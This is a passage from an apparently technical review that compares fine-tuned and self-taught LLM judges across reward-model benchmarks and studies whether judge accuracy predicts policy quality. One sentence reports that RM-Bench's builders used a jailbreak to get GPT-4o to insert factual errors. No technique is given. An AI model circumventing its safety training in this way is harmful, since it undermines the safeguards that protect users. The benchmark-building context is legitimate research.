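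Focus scores also depend heavily on training data. *RewardBench 2* reports results for scalar reward models trained from the same starting model on two different preference collections. With data from Ai2's Tulu 3 project, the best model scored 71.3 on Focus and 74.3 on Factuality. With Skywork's data, it scored 93.7 on Focus but only 62.9 on Factuality. Skywork's data also led on Focus with each of the four other starting models, by 7 to 17 points. The paper doesn't establish what in the Skywork data causes this, and the result applies to self-taught judges only by analogy because the models tested were scalar. But it shows that a high Focus score can go with mediocre fact-checking. Comparisons of self-taught judges with other systems on RewardBench 2 should therefore also include the average without Focus.

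### Earlier judges and their own test sets

Tests of other fine-tuned judges had already shown that results can be misleading when the test set resembles the training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four open judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus). Each judge's developers had reported results comparable to those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, mostly on test sets built like the judge's training data.

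Huang and colleagues ran the judges on one another's test sets. Prometheus grades single answers, and on its own test its grades correlated at 0.86 with the reference grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's. Even when the researchers had it grade both answers and compared the grades, it was right on only 54 percent of JudgeLM's pairs, compared with 84 percent for GPT-4. JudgeLM came within two points of GPT-4 on its own test but trailed it by 18 points on MT-Bench, which has multi-turn conversations.

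A further experiment suggests why. Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model that outputs only a category, on the same data as JudgeLM. It scored 81.3 percent on JudgeLM's test, close to JudgeLM's 82.4. A judge evidently didn't need to reason about the answers to do well on that test. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for a single task.

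All four judges did very badly on the LLMBar subsets that resemble the Self-Taught Evaluator's training data. They were right on 17 to 23 percent of Neighbor pairs and 17 to 26 percent of GPTInst pairs. The Self-Taught Evaluator must have been right on at least 68 percent of the two subsets combined. Its training pairs may be part of the reason, but its size is too. It has 70 billion parameters, while the older judges have 7 or 13 billion, and its seed model already scored 43 percent before any training as a judge.

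The older judges also learned from the verdicts of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or people rather than from their own, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion applies to the Self-Taught Evaluator only by extension. The Self-Taught Evaluator's 5.5-point gain on HelpSteer2, whose pairs were built differently, is evidence that it learned more than how to recognize the kind of rejected answer in its training pairs.

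## How self-taught judges score on newer benchmarks

Researchers have published several harder benchmarks since HelpSteer2, and self-taught judges have scores on most of them. The judges usually beat the models they started from, but the margin ranges from almost 20 points to slightly below zero. Interpreting these margins requires knowing where each benchmark's wrong answers come from and what counts as a correct verdict.

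### RM-Bench: small errors in different styles

Many RewardBench pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, so a judge can do well by recognizing the better writer. *RM-Bench* avoids this by using GPT-4o to write almost all the answers, right and wrong. The paper reports 1,327 prompts, of which 529 are math, 441 safety, 228 code and 129 chat. For chat, it uses a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) to make GPT-4o put factual errors into its own correct answers. For math and code, it samples several attempts at each problem and keeps one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

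The errors can be tiny. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one is identical except that it says entanglement. A scalar reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, and gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

To measure this bias toward length, the benchmark uses GPT-4o to rewrite every answer in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In chat, the short answers average 40 tokens and the Markdown ones more than 400. The judge compares each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Suppose a judge has the following accuracies, in percent.

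| Style of the right answer | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer in Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75 | 55 | 45 |
| Detailed | 90 | 72 | 62 |
| Markdown | 95 | 85 | 69 |

Normal accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, where both answers have the same style: (75 + 72 + 69) / 3 = 72. Easy accuracy is the mean of the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer is more elaborate: (90 + 95 + 85) / 3 = 90. Hard accuracy is the mean of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer is more elaborate: (55 + 45 + 62) / 3 = 54. The average of all nine cells is 72.

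A judge that could only recognize elaborate style would score 100 percent on easy pairs, 50 on normal ones and 0 on hard ones. Its average would be 50, no better than guessing. The gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how strongly a judge prefers elaborate style. The best model in the original 2024 results, a Skywork scalar reward model, scored 89.0, 74.7 and 46.6, an average of 70.1.

RM-Bench has new answers, but *RewardBench 2* points out that it uses the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, so the two benchmarks are not independent tests of self-taught judges. Land and Bikel also found many suspect labels in RM-Bench's hard chat pairs. Those pairs make up a twelfth of the overall score, so even if all the suspect labels are wrong, they lower a perfect judge's score by only about 2.6 points.

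### RewardBench 2: one right answer among four

Most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions from real users. The benchmark has six equally weighted domains. In all of them except Ties, the judge has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25 percent.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often deep in the text |
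| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They handle a risky request badly |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different prompt |
| Ties | 102 | They are false, while several other answers are equally right |

A Ties prompt might ask for a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all seven correct colors above every wrong one, and the gap between the correct and wrong colors' scores should be larger than the differences among the correct colors' scores.

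Scores are about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, but part of the drop comes from the four-answer format. Suppose a judge prefers the right answer to any one wrong answer 93 percent of the time. To choose correctly among four answers, it has to win three such comparisons. If its errors are independent, the probability is

0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.80

A judge that scores 93 percent on pairs can score about 80 percent on sets of four without judging any worse. Its score on sets of four would range from 79 percent if no two errors fell on the same prompt to 93 percent if the errors against each rival all fell on the same prompts. Real errors tend to fall on the same prompts, because a right answer that looks unappealing can lose to all three rivals.

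But the format can't explain the whole drop. By the same calculation, INF-ORM, the scalar model that scored 95.1 on RewardBench, should get at least 86 on sets of four. It scored 76.5, so the new questions must also be harder for it.

None of the self-taught judges discussed so far seems to have a published RewardBench 2 score. The tables in *RewardBench 2* include none of them, and the papers on the Self-Taught Evaluator and EvalPlanner came out before the benchmark. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report a score on it for J1 either.

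A good RM-Bench score is weak evidence of how a judge would score on RewardBench 2, so it can't reliably fill in the missing scores. The two benchmarks correlate at 0.96 across 17 scalar reward models that the RewardBench 2 team trained, but that group includes models deliberately trained on reversed labels, which stretches the range of scores and raises the correlation. Nine ordinary models from the group scored between 65.9 and 69.1 on RM-Bench but from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2.

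### JudgeBench: hard questions with known answers

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the idea that a model that often gets a question wrong will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept only the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. This left 350 answer pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition math and 42 on programming. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, their style offers few clues about which is right. They also removed answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their formatting.

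JudgeBench scores judges by position-consistent accuracy. A judge that guesses at random in each order of the two answers scores 25 percent, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0. A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score in either position, so guessing gives it 50 percent. The gap between JudgeBench scores in the 60s for scalar models and in the 40s for judges therefore overstates the difference in their ability.

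### PPE: human votes and checkable answers

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, has two parts. PPE-Preference contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to their own questions. About 6,100 people cast the votes, in more than 121 languages. Roughly 10,000 pairs remain without ties.

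PPE-Correctness uses five existing tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Four models each answered every sampled question 32 times. The developers dropped most questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, then made five pairs per remaining question, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The models weren't prompted to make mistakes, so the wrong answers are closer to the errors a reward model has to judge in use. Guessing gives 50 percent on both parts.

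The judge's prompt greatly affects PPE-Correctness scores. When prompted to write their own answers first, Claude 3.5 scored 68 percent, GPT-4o-mini 63 and Llama-3.1-70B 63. With a plainer prompt, the same models scored 59, 56 and 59.

### The Self-Taught Evaluator

Saha and colleagues tested the Self-Taught Evaluator and, for comparison, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They used a later version of the judge, which scored 90.0 on RewardBench. They don't say which Llama model it started from, so the differences below may not be exact comparisons of scores before and after training.

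| Test | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Self-Taught Evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 64.9 | 73.6 | +8.7 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 68.9 | 75.9 | +7.0 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 62.6 | 72.4 | +9.8 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 63.3 | 72.4 | +9.1 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 50.3 | 48.3 | −2.0 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 53.9 | 52.6 | −1.3 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 36.7 | 40.8 | +4.1 |
| JudgeBench, math | 64.3 | 57.1 | −7.2 |
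| JudgeBench, coding | 50.0 | 38.1 | −11.9 |

The RM-Bench lead is much too large to be chance, and it is largest on normal pairs, where style doesn't indicate which answer is better. The judge must have become better at finding errors, not just less biased toward long answers. Llama-3.1-70B had little of that bias to begin with, since its easy and hard scores were already within six points of each other.

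On JudgeBench, the self-taught judge and Llama score too close together to distinguish. They differ by two points, or seven of the 350 pairs, and independent scores would have to differ by about seven points to be significant. The 12-point loss in coding amounts to only five pairs. The self-taught judge's score of 48.3 is well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but so was Llama's, and nothing suggests that the training helped.

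The two results are consistent if the judge learned to look for errors more carefully but not to solve harder problems. A careful reader can spot a wrong word in an answer about Schrödinger's cat, but a judge more or less has to solve a competition problem to find the flaw in an answer to it.

### EvalPlanner and J1 against their seed models

Whitehouse and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested EvalPlanner and J1 in two sizes, with both judges trained from the same Llama models on the same synthetic pairs. They also tested "distilled" versions of Llama, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 reasoning examples from its R1 model. These models learned to reason at length but had no special training as judges. The last column shows scores on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that Saha and colleagues made. In each pair, one answer meets all the constraints in the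 prompt, such as a word limit, and the other breaks at least one.

| Change from the seed model (points) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE-Correctness | PPE-Preference | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner, 8B | +13.5 | +14.1 | −2.1 | −1.7 | −0.9 | +15.1 |
| J1, 8B | +16.2 | +19.4 | +9.7 | +4.5 | +3.9 | +18.1 |
| R1-distilled, 8B | +4.2 | +15.3 | −1.8 | +3.7 | +3.0 | +10.7 |
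| EvalPlanner, 70B | +8.4 | +12.6 | +8.0 | +4.5 | −0.3 | +13.2 |
| J1, 70B | +7.9 | +13.2 | +11.4 | +7.2 | +0.4 | +17.1 |
| R1-distilled, 70B | +1.5 | +11.3 | −2.6 | +5.4 | +0.2 | +2.4 |

The small EvalPlanner is a warning against relying on RewardBench. It gained about 14 points over its seed on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, but scored slightly below its seed on JudgeBench and both parts of PPE. Chance could explain each of these three losses, but a judge that had really improved by 14 points would be unlikely to show no gain on all three tests. RewardBench and RM-Bench share prompts, so their scores can easily rise together.

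J1 learned from the same pairs as EvalPlanner and improved on every test at 8B, so the data alone doesn't determine whether a gain carries over. Whitehouse and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, in which the judge keeps generating new judgments during training, whereas EvalPlanner learned from judgments collected in two batches. Size also matters, since EvalPlanner's gains did carry over to JudgeBench and PPE-Correctness at 70B.

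Even at 70B, the gain on JudgeBench depends on the seed model. Saha and colleagues trained EvalPlanner from both Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.3. The two versions scored almost the same on RewardBench (93.9 and 93.8), but on JudgeBench the Llama-3.1 version gained 0.6 points over its seed and the Llama-3.3 version gained 8.0. The table above includes only the Llama-3.3 version, which makes EvalPlanner look more reliable than it is.

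### Better verdicts or steadier ones

JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval count a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the answers in both orders. A judge can therefore score higher by becoming more accurate or by changing its verdict less often when the answers are swapped. For the 8B models, Whitehouse and colleagues report JudgeBench results for each order separately, so readers can tell the two effects apart.

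| JudgeBench, 8B models | One order | Other order | Mean of the two | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (seed) | 67.4 | 42.3 | 54.9 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner | 38.2 | 62.8 | 50.5 | 30.3 |
| J1 | 63.1 | 51.4 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| J1, rewarded only when right in both orders | 52.3 | 64.6 | 58.5 | 45.4 |

J1's gain of 9.7 points on JudgeBench falls to 2.4 when accuracy is averaged over the two answer orders, and a gain that small could be due to chance. J1 mostly learned to give the same verdict in both orders. This is useful because a judge whose choice depends on the order of the answers gives a policy an arbitrary training signal, but it isn't the improvement in reasoning that a higher JudgeBench score seems to indicate.

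J1's variant that rates one answer at a time shows the same thing. Answer order can't affect its ratings, but it can give both answers the same rating, which counts as a miss. At 8B, training raised its JudgeBench score from 46.3 to 57.7 and cut the share of ties from 26.9 to 8.0 percent. The gain came from having fewer ties, since the seed model and the trained model were each right on 63 percent of the pairs they didn't tie.

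The results on PPE-Correctness are more favorable. J1-8B gained 4.5 points in one order and 4.3 in the other, so its verdicts improved. Small EvalPlanner reversed its verdict on only 25.7 percent of pairs, compared with 44.1 percent for the seed. It was right in both orders more often (37.3 percent, up from 30.2), but it was also wrong in both orders more often (about 37 percent, up from about 26).

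Whitehouse and colleagues don't give the 70B seed's results by order, so the same calculation isn't possible for the larger judges, but the distilled models offer indirect evidence. At 70B, general reasoning training did nearly as well as J1 on RM-Bench and PPE. J1 was clearly ahead on RewardBench (by 6.4 points), which resembles its training pairs, and on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval (by 14.0 and 14.7 points), where consistency is rewarded. These are roughly the benchmarks where one would expect special training as a judge to help, since J1 saw every training pair in both orders. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the distilled models, though, because every judgment was capped at 4,096 tokens and these models tend to write long ones.

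It is also unclear how RM-Bench was scored. Saha and colleagues say they counted only verdicts that were right in both response orders, while Whitehouse and colleagues report the same scores and say they used a single order. Comparing the seed model with the judge is fair in either case, since both were scored by the same rule. But a judge's 82 can't safely be compared with a scalar model's 70, and if the stricter rule applied, some of the RM-Bench gains are also gains in consistency.

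### Practice on MATH problems

EvalPlanner and J1 trained only on WildChat prompts and MATH problems, not on questions from the other four tests in PPE-Correctness. If practice on similar problems explained their gains, the gains should be largest on PPE's MATH questions.

| Change from the seed (points) | General knowledge | MATH | Science | Programming | Precise instructions | Mean without MATH |
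|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner, 8B | +0.7 | −3.9 | −1.1 | −2.4 | −2.8 | −1.4 |
| J1, 8B | +9.3 | +7.1 | +1.8 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +3.8 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | +6.3 | +8.6 | +3.2 | +2.6 | +2.0 | +3.5 |
| J1, 70B | +6.9 | +12.9 | +4.7 | +6.4 | +5.0 | +5.8 |

Both large judges improved most on MATH, as expected if practice on math problems helped them. But leaving MATH out lowers J1-70B's overall gain only from 7.2 to 5.8 points and EvalPlanner-70B's from 4.5 to 3.5, so practice accounts for at most a quarter of either gain. The small EvalPlanner had the same practice and did worse on MATH than on anything else.

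It is unclear whether any judge saw test problems during training. Neither Saha and colleagues nor Whitehouse and colleagues say which part of MATH their training problems came from. The PPE paper says only that its developers chose 500 questions at random from each source, and RM-Bench also takes its math problems from MATH. JudgeBench instead uses competition problems taken from another benchmark, LiveBench. On JudgeBench's math problems, which make up only 56 pairs, EvalPlanner scored 14 points higher than its seed model when it started from Llama-3.3 and 4 points lower when it started from Llama-3.1.

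Saha and colleagues tested more directly how well training on one kind of prompt transfers to others. They trained one EvalPlanner on only 2,500 MATH pairs and another on only 2,500 WildChat pairs, both starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| RewardBench section | Seed | MATH pairs only | WildChat pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.2 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| Safety | 82.8 | 90.1 | 91.7 |
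| Reasoning | 86.0 | 93.4 | 89.3 |

Each source of training pairs helped most in the sections closest to it, but its lead there was only a few points. Training only on MATH pairs raised Safety by 7.3 points and Chat Hard by 9.6. The MATH pairs contain no answers to modified prompts, so most of EvalPlanner's improvement in Chat Hard doesn't require training pairs that resemble the test. At least for a judge trained with DPO, this is better evidence about whether such pairs are needed than Wang and colleagues' comparisons. The extra 3.1 points from WildChat pairs could still come from that resemblance.

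### Why human votes barely move

At 70B, neither judge improved at predicting the votes in PPE-Preference. The changes of −0.3 and +0.4 points are well within chance, even with 10,000 pairs. Both judges improved on PPE-Correctness, so self-taught judges may learn to find checkable errors but nothing about what people like. This is plausible because each rejected answer in the training data either addresses the wrong question or reaches the wrong result, and the pairs don't show whether people prefer a warm tone or a short list.

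However, the votes may just leave little room for improvement. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 68.0, only 2.1 points above the Llama-3.3-70B seed. A scalar model that DeepSeek trained on 237,000 preference pairs scored 68.3. Disagreement among the voters probably holds scores down, although the Skywork model scored 79.8.

Two other results count against a strict division between errors and taste. J1-8B gained 3.9 points on the votes, perhaps because people often vote for the correct answer, which its weak seed often failed to recognize. The Self-Taught Evaluator came to agree more often with HelpSteer2's human raters. The results suggest that training on synthetic pairs helps a judge agree with people when the better answer is better for a reason the judge can check, and that more of the same training adds little once the seed is good at that.

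Self-taught judges therefore can't fully replace human votes. Those votes still contain information that none of these judges learned from synthetic pairs, and developers need it to build a chatbot that pleases its users.

### GPT-4o and reasoning models on the same tests

The newer benchmarks also bear on the claim that self-taught judges match the best commercial models. On PPE as a whole, J1-70B scored 69.6 and GPT-4o scored 62.3. But the Llama-3.3-70B seed had already scored 65.8, so an ordinary open model was ahead of GPT-4o before any training as a judge. GPT-4o's result also looks too low. Whitehouse and colleagues copied it from earlier work, and GPT-4o's 57.6 on PPE-Correctness is below the 63 that the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached with a good prompt. J1 may owe some of its gain to the same technique, since it learned during training to write a reference answer before comparing the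 two responses.

DeepSeek-R1 is a harder opponent, and Whitehouse and colleagues ran it on every benchmark.

| Test | J1, 70B | OpenAI o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.3 | 87.1 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | 82.7 | 80.8 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench | 60.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| PPE-Correctness | 72.9 | 71.3 | 76.5 |
| PPE-Preference | 66.3 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 69.3 | 62.9 | 71.7 |

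J1 beats R1 only on RewardBench, which J1's developers used to choose the model. R1 leads on the other five tests by 1.7 to 8.9 points. Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1 is superior on tasks without a checkable answer, based on RewardBench's Chat Hard and Safety sections. But R1 is better than J1 at predicting the human votes in PPE-Preference, which are the least checkable labels in the table.

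J1-70B scores higher than o1-mini on five of six tests. It is also many times smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so it costs less to run on millions of answers. It is fair to say that J1-70B matches a small commercial reasoning model of 2024, but a reader who saw only the RewardBench scores would have concluded that it surpassed R1.

Taking the majority verdict from 32 judgments per pair raised J1-70B's PPE-Correctness score only slightly, from 72.9 to 73.7. The variant that rates single answers benefits far more from repeated runs, because averaging 32 ratings breaks ties. Its PPE-Correctness score rose from 65.0 to 74.8 and its PPE-Preference score from 50.6 to 65.1. This matters for anyone who wants a numeric reward from a self-taught judge, since a single rating misses many of the distinctions the model can make.

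### Results from 2026

*J-Zero* (2026) trains three models together without any outside data: one writes questions, one answers them, and a judge compares the answers. Some of its experiments start from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has not had the usual tuning on instructions and human preferences. The earlier recipes all started from a tuned model, so these experiments are a more demanding test of learning without human labels. The paper reports that training improved the judge's score on RM-Bench, a benchmark unrelated to the pairs the system generates.

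The labels in this system are noisy. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two answers in one type of training pair, it preferred the one marked as chosen in more than 60 percent of cases in every round. The developers take this as a sign that the labels are reliable, but a large minority could still be wrong. Noise on that scale needn't prevent learning, because random errors tend to cancel out. The developers also say their main goal was a judge that keeps up with the model it is training, rather than a strong standalone judge.

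Specialist fields are a harder test of transfer, because a judge may lack the knowledge to see an error. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote the grading criteria, and the team kept a pair only if a person agreed with the automatic grading. The main comparison includes none of the self-taught judges, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

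General models did best, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 86.9 percent. The best fine-tuned reward model scored 78.3. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 scored 70.9, below GPT-4o's 74.6. Much of this gap is due to size, so comparing models of the same size and family is fairer to the fine-tuned reward models.

| Fine-tuned reward model | Legal accuracy | General model of the same family | Legal accuracy |
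|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 78.1 | Qwen3-8B | 75.7 |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.8 |

Training on general preferences raised scores by 2.4 to 3.5 points in each case, about as much as chance could produce in a single comparison of this size. The same training had put the first of these models at the top of several general benchmarks.

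Giving the judge a reference answer helped much more. Qwen3-14B, a general model, rose from 77.8 to 86.1 percent when it could read the correct answer alongside the two candidates, which brought it level with Claude Opus 4.7 without a reference answer. Practice in comparing answers can't teach the judge a statute it doesn't know. A developer who wants a self-taught judge for law would probably gain more from collecting reference answers than from another round of synthetic pairs.

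## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy

A developer who uses a self-taught judge as a reward model assumes that a more accurate judge will produce a better policy. To test this, researchers train or steer the same initial policy with several reward models, keep everything else the same, and check whether the reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better results. Training requires a separate run for each reward model, so the training studies below cover only 4 to 17 reward models each.

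Most of these studies report a correlation coefficient. Pearson's r is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line. Spearman's coefficient compares only the rank order.

### Ten reward models with controlled label noise

People cannot judge every answer a policy writes, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model in place of human judgment. They trained ten scalar reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 pairings.

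Accuracy in this experiment is the share of RewardBench pairs that a copy ranks the same way as the model that serves as ground truth. The experiment uses RewardBench's prompts and answers but not its labels.

Each reward model also steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once through best-of-N and once through PPO. Wen and colleagues measured the result with what they call the normalised drop ratio:

ratio = (copy − start) / (truth − start)

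All three terms are average scores from the reward model treated as the truth. "Start" is the original policy's score, "copy" is the score after optimizing the policy with the copy, and "truth" is the score after optimizing it with the true model under the same settings. If these scores are 2, 5 and 6, the ratio is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75, so optimizing with the copy produced three-quarters of the improvement from the true model. If the copy instead lowers the score from 2 to 1, the ratio is −0.25.

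| Relationship between accuracy and the ratio | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate copy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate copy. The choice scores 1 if that copy's policy ranks first among the nine, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Picking at random would average 0.31, and always getting the second-best policy would score 0.50.

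Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. Still, accuracy accounts for about 57 percent of the variation in best-of-N results and 41 percent in PPO (the squares of the Pearson correlations), which many developers would find useful. These correlations may overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality in practice, because the ten models share a starting model and differ mainly in label noise, while the reward models a developer chooses among also differ in size, origin and training data.

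Scores for individual sections predicted results on the matching prompts less well in PPO than in best-of-N. In best-of-N, accuracy on math pairs predicted results on math prompts better than accuracy on any other section did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.61. In PPO the same correlation was 0.15, and accuracy on Safety pairs predicted results on Chat prompts (0.61) better than accuracy on Chat pairs did (0.35). Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts influence one another during PPO. The Self-Taught Evaluator gained mostly in Chat Hard and Safety, but a policy trained with it would not necessarily improve mostly in those areas.

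They also tested the common complaint that benchmark answers come from the wrong models by replacing RewardBench's answers with new ones from the policy's own starting model. The Spearman correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most predictive pairs contained a very good answer and a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-N.

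### Nine policies ranked by human voters

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had people judge policies trained with nine popular reward models, all of which output numerical scores and ranked high on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The top answer became the chosen one, and a random answer from the ranking became the rejected one. The team then trained Llama on each of the nine datasets with DPO and put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where users cast 12,190 votes.

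The table below shows the resulting Arena scores alongside two measures that LMArena published for the same reward models on difficult prompts. Accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with individual votes. Rank agreement is the Spearman correlation between the reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots and the voters' ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes (%) | Rank agreement | Arena score of the policy |
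|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (Llama before DPO) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3 | 0.86 | 1172 |

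Training with four of the nine reward models produced a policy no better than the starting one. The best and worst policies are 44 Arena points apart, so on the usual Arena scale the best would beat the worst about 56 percent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

Among these nine, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. Skywork-Gemma-27B led RewardBench at the time with 93.8, and its policy scored 1173. Skywork-Llama-8B had 92.5 and ArmoRM 90.8, and their policies scored 1176 and 1189. This doesn't show that RewardBench is useless, because the team had picked models from near the top, and within a narrow range of scores, small differences in style or training data can easily outweigh differences in accuracy. Wen and colleagues had not selected their models for high scores, which is probably one reason their correlation is positive.

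The team's own benchmark, PPE, predicted the Arena scores much better, with a correlation of 0.77. Its best measure was accuracy on human votes. But with nine models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures across many categories after collecting the votes, so the best one will look good partly by luck. PPE's preference votes come from Chatbot Arena, so the result may hold mainly for policies meant to please that site's users.

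The self-taught judges EvalPlanner and J1 were barely more accurate than their 70B seed models at predicting human votes. If the preceding finding applies to these judges, much of their gain on other benchmarks might do little to improve a policy trained with DPO and ranked by voters.

In the table, Skywork-Gemma-27B came closest to the voters' ranking of the 20 chatbots, but it was the least accurate on individual answers, and training with it produced one of the worst policies. LMArena suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank agreement to choose one for evaluation. A self-taught judge that ranks finished systems well could therefore still be a poor reward model.

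### RM-Bench's four reward models

*RM-Bench* reports a smaller check with four scalar reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset. Each reward model had a corresponding policy, trained with PPO on the same prompts and settings. The correlation between reward-model accuracy and the policies' results in math, code and safety was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench.

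If there were no relationship, a correlation at least as strong as 0.55 would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, and one at least as strong as 0.21 about half the time. These probabilities fit a calculation on 12 data points, so the team probably counted each reward model three times, once per subject. Four reward models are too few to show that one benchmark predicts better than the other, and the difference between 0.55 and 0.21 could easily be due to chance.

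The choice of measure may also have helped produce this result. The team used RM-Bench's hard accuracy for math and safety but its normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code answers nearly always share one style. All four reward models were also weak. Tulu 2.5 reward models trained on these datasets averaged between 52.2 and 60.1 percent on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50. Self-taught judges score far higher, so this study provides little evidence about them.

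Among the same four models, the better a reward model was at preferring a plain correct chat answer to an elaborate wrong one, the less the score of the policy trained with it fell when a test corrected for length and formatting.

### Best-of-N with 113 reward models

*RewardBench 2* has the largest sample, with 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early-stage version of Ai2's Tulu 3 model, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests of math, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. *RewardBench 2* then took the answers each reward model rated highest and scored them as if they were the policy's own. The reward models' average scores on the benchmark and on these tests correlated at 0.87.

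This is strong evidence that benchmark accuracy matters for selecting answers, which makes sense because both the benchmark and answer selection require a reward model to find the best of several fixed answers. The wide range of scores in the sample also raises the correlation.

The choice of reward model matters only if the policy makes mistakes. The team tried stronger policies, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that too many of their 16 answers were correct. With those policies, even the scores on different tests stopped correlating with one another. A developer with a strong policy should therefore expect less benefit from a more accurate reward model, at least on questions the policy can usually answer.

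Among the benchmark's domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with best-of-N results, and Focus and Ties had lower ones. RewardBench 2 points out that none of the seven tests directly measures the skills in Focus and Ties, so the low correlations don't make those domains worthless. But Focus is the domain whose wrong answers most resemble the Self-Taught Evaluator's training data. A self-taught judge could therefore raise its Focus score without getting much better at picking correct answers to math or knowledge questions.

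### Seventeen PPO runs

The same team used 17 scalar reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Ai2's DPO version, trained on the same preference data as many of these reward models, scores 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
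| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
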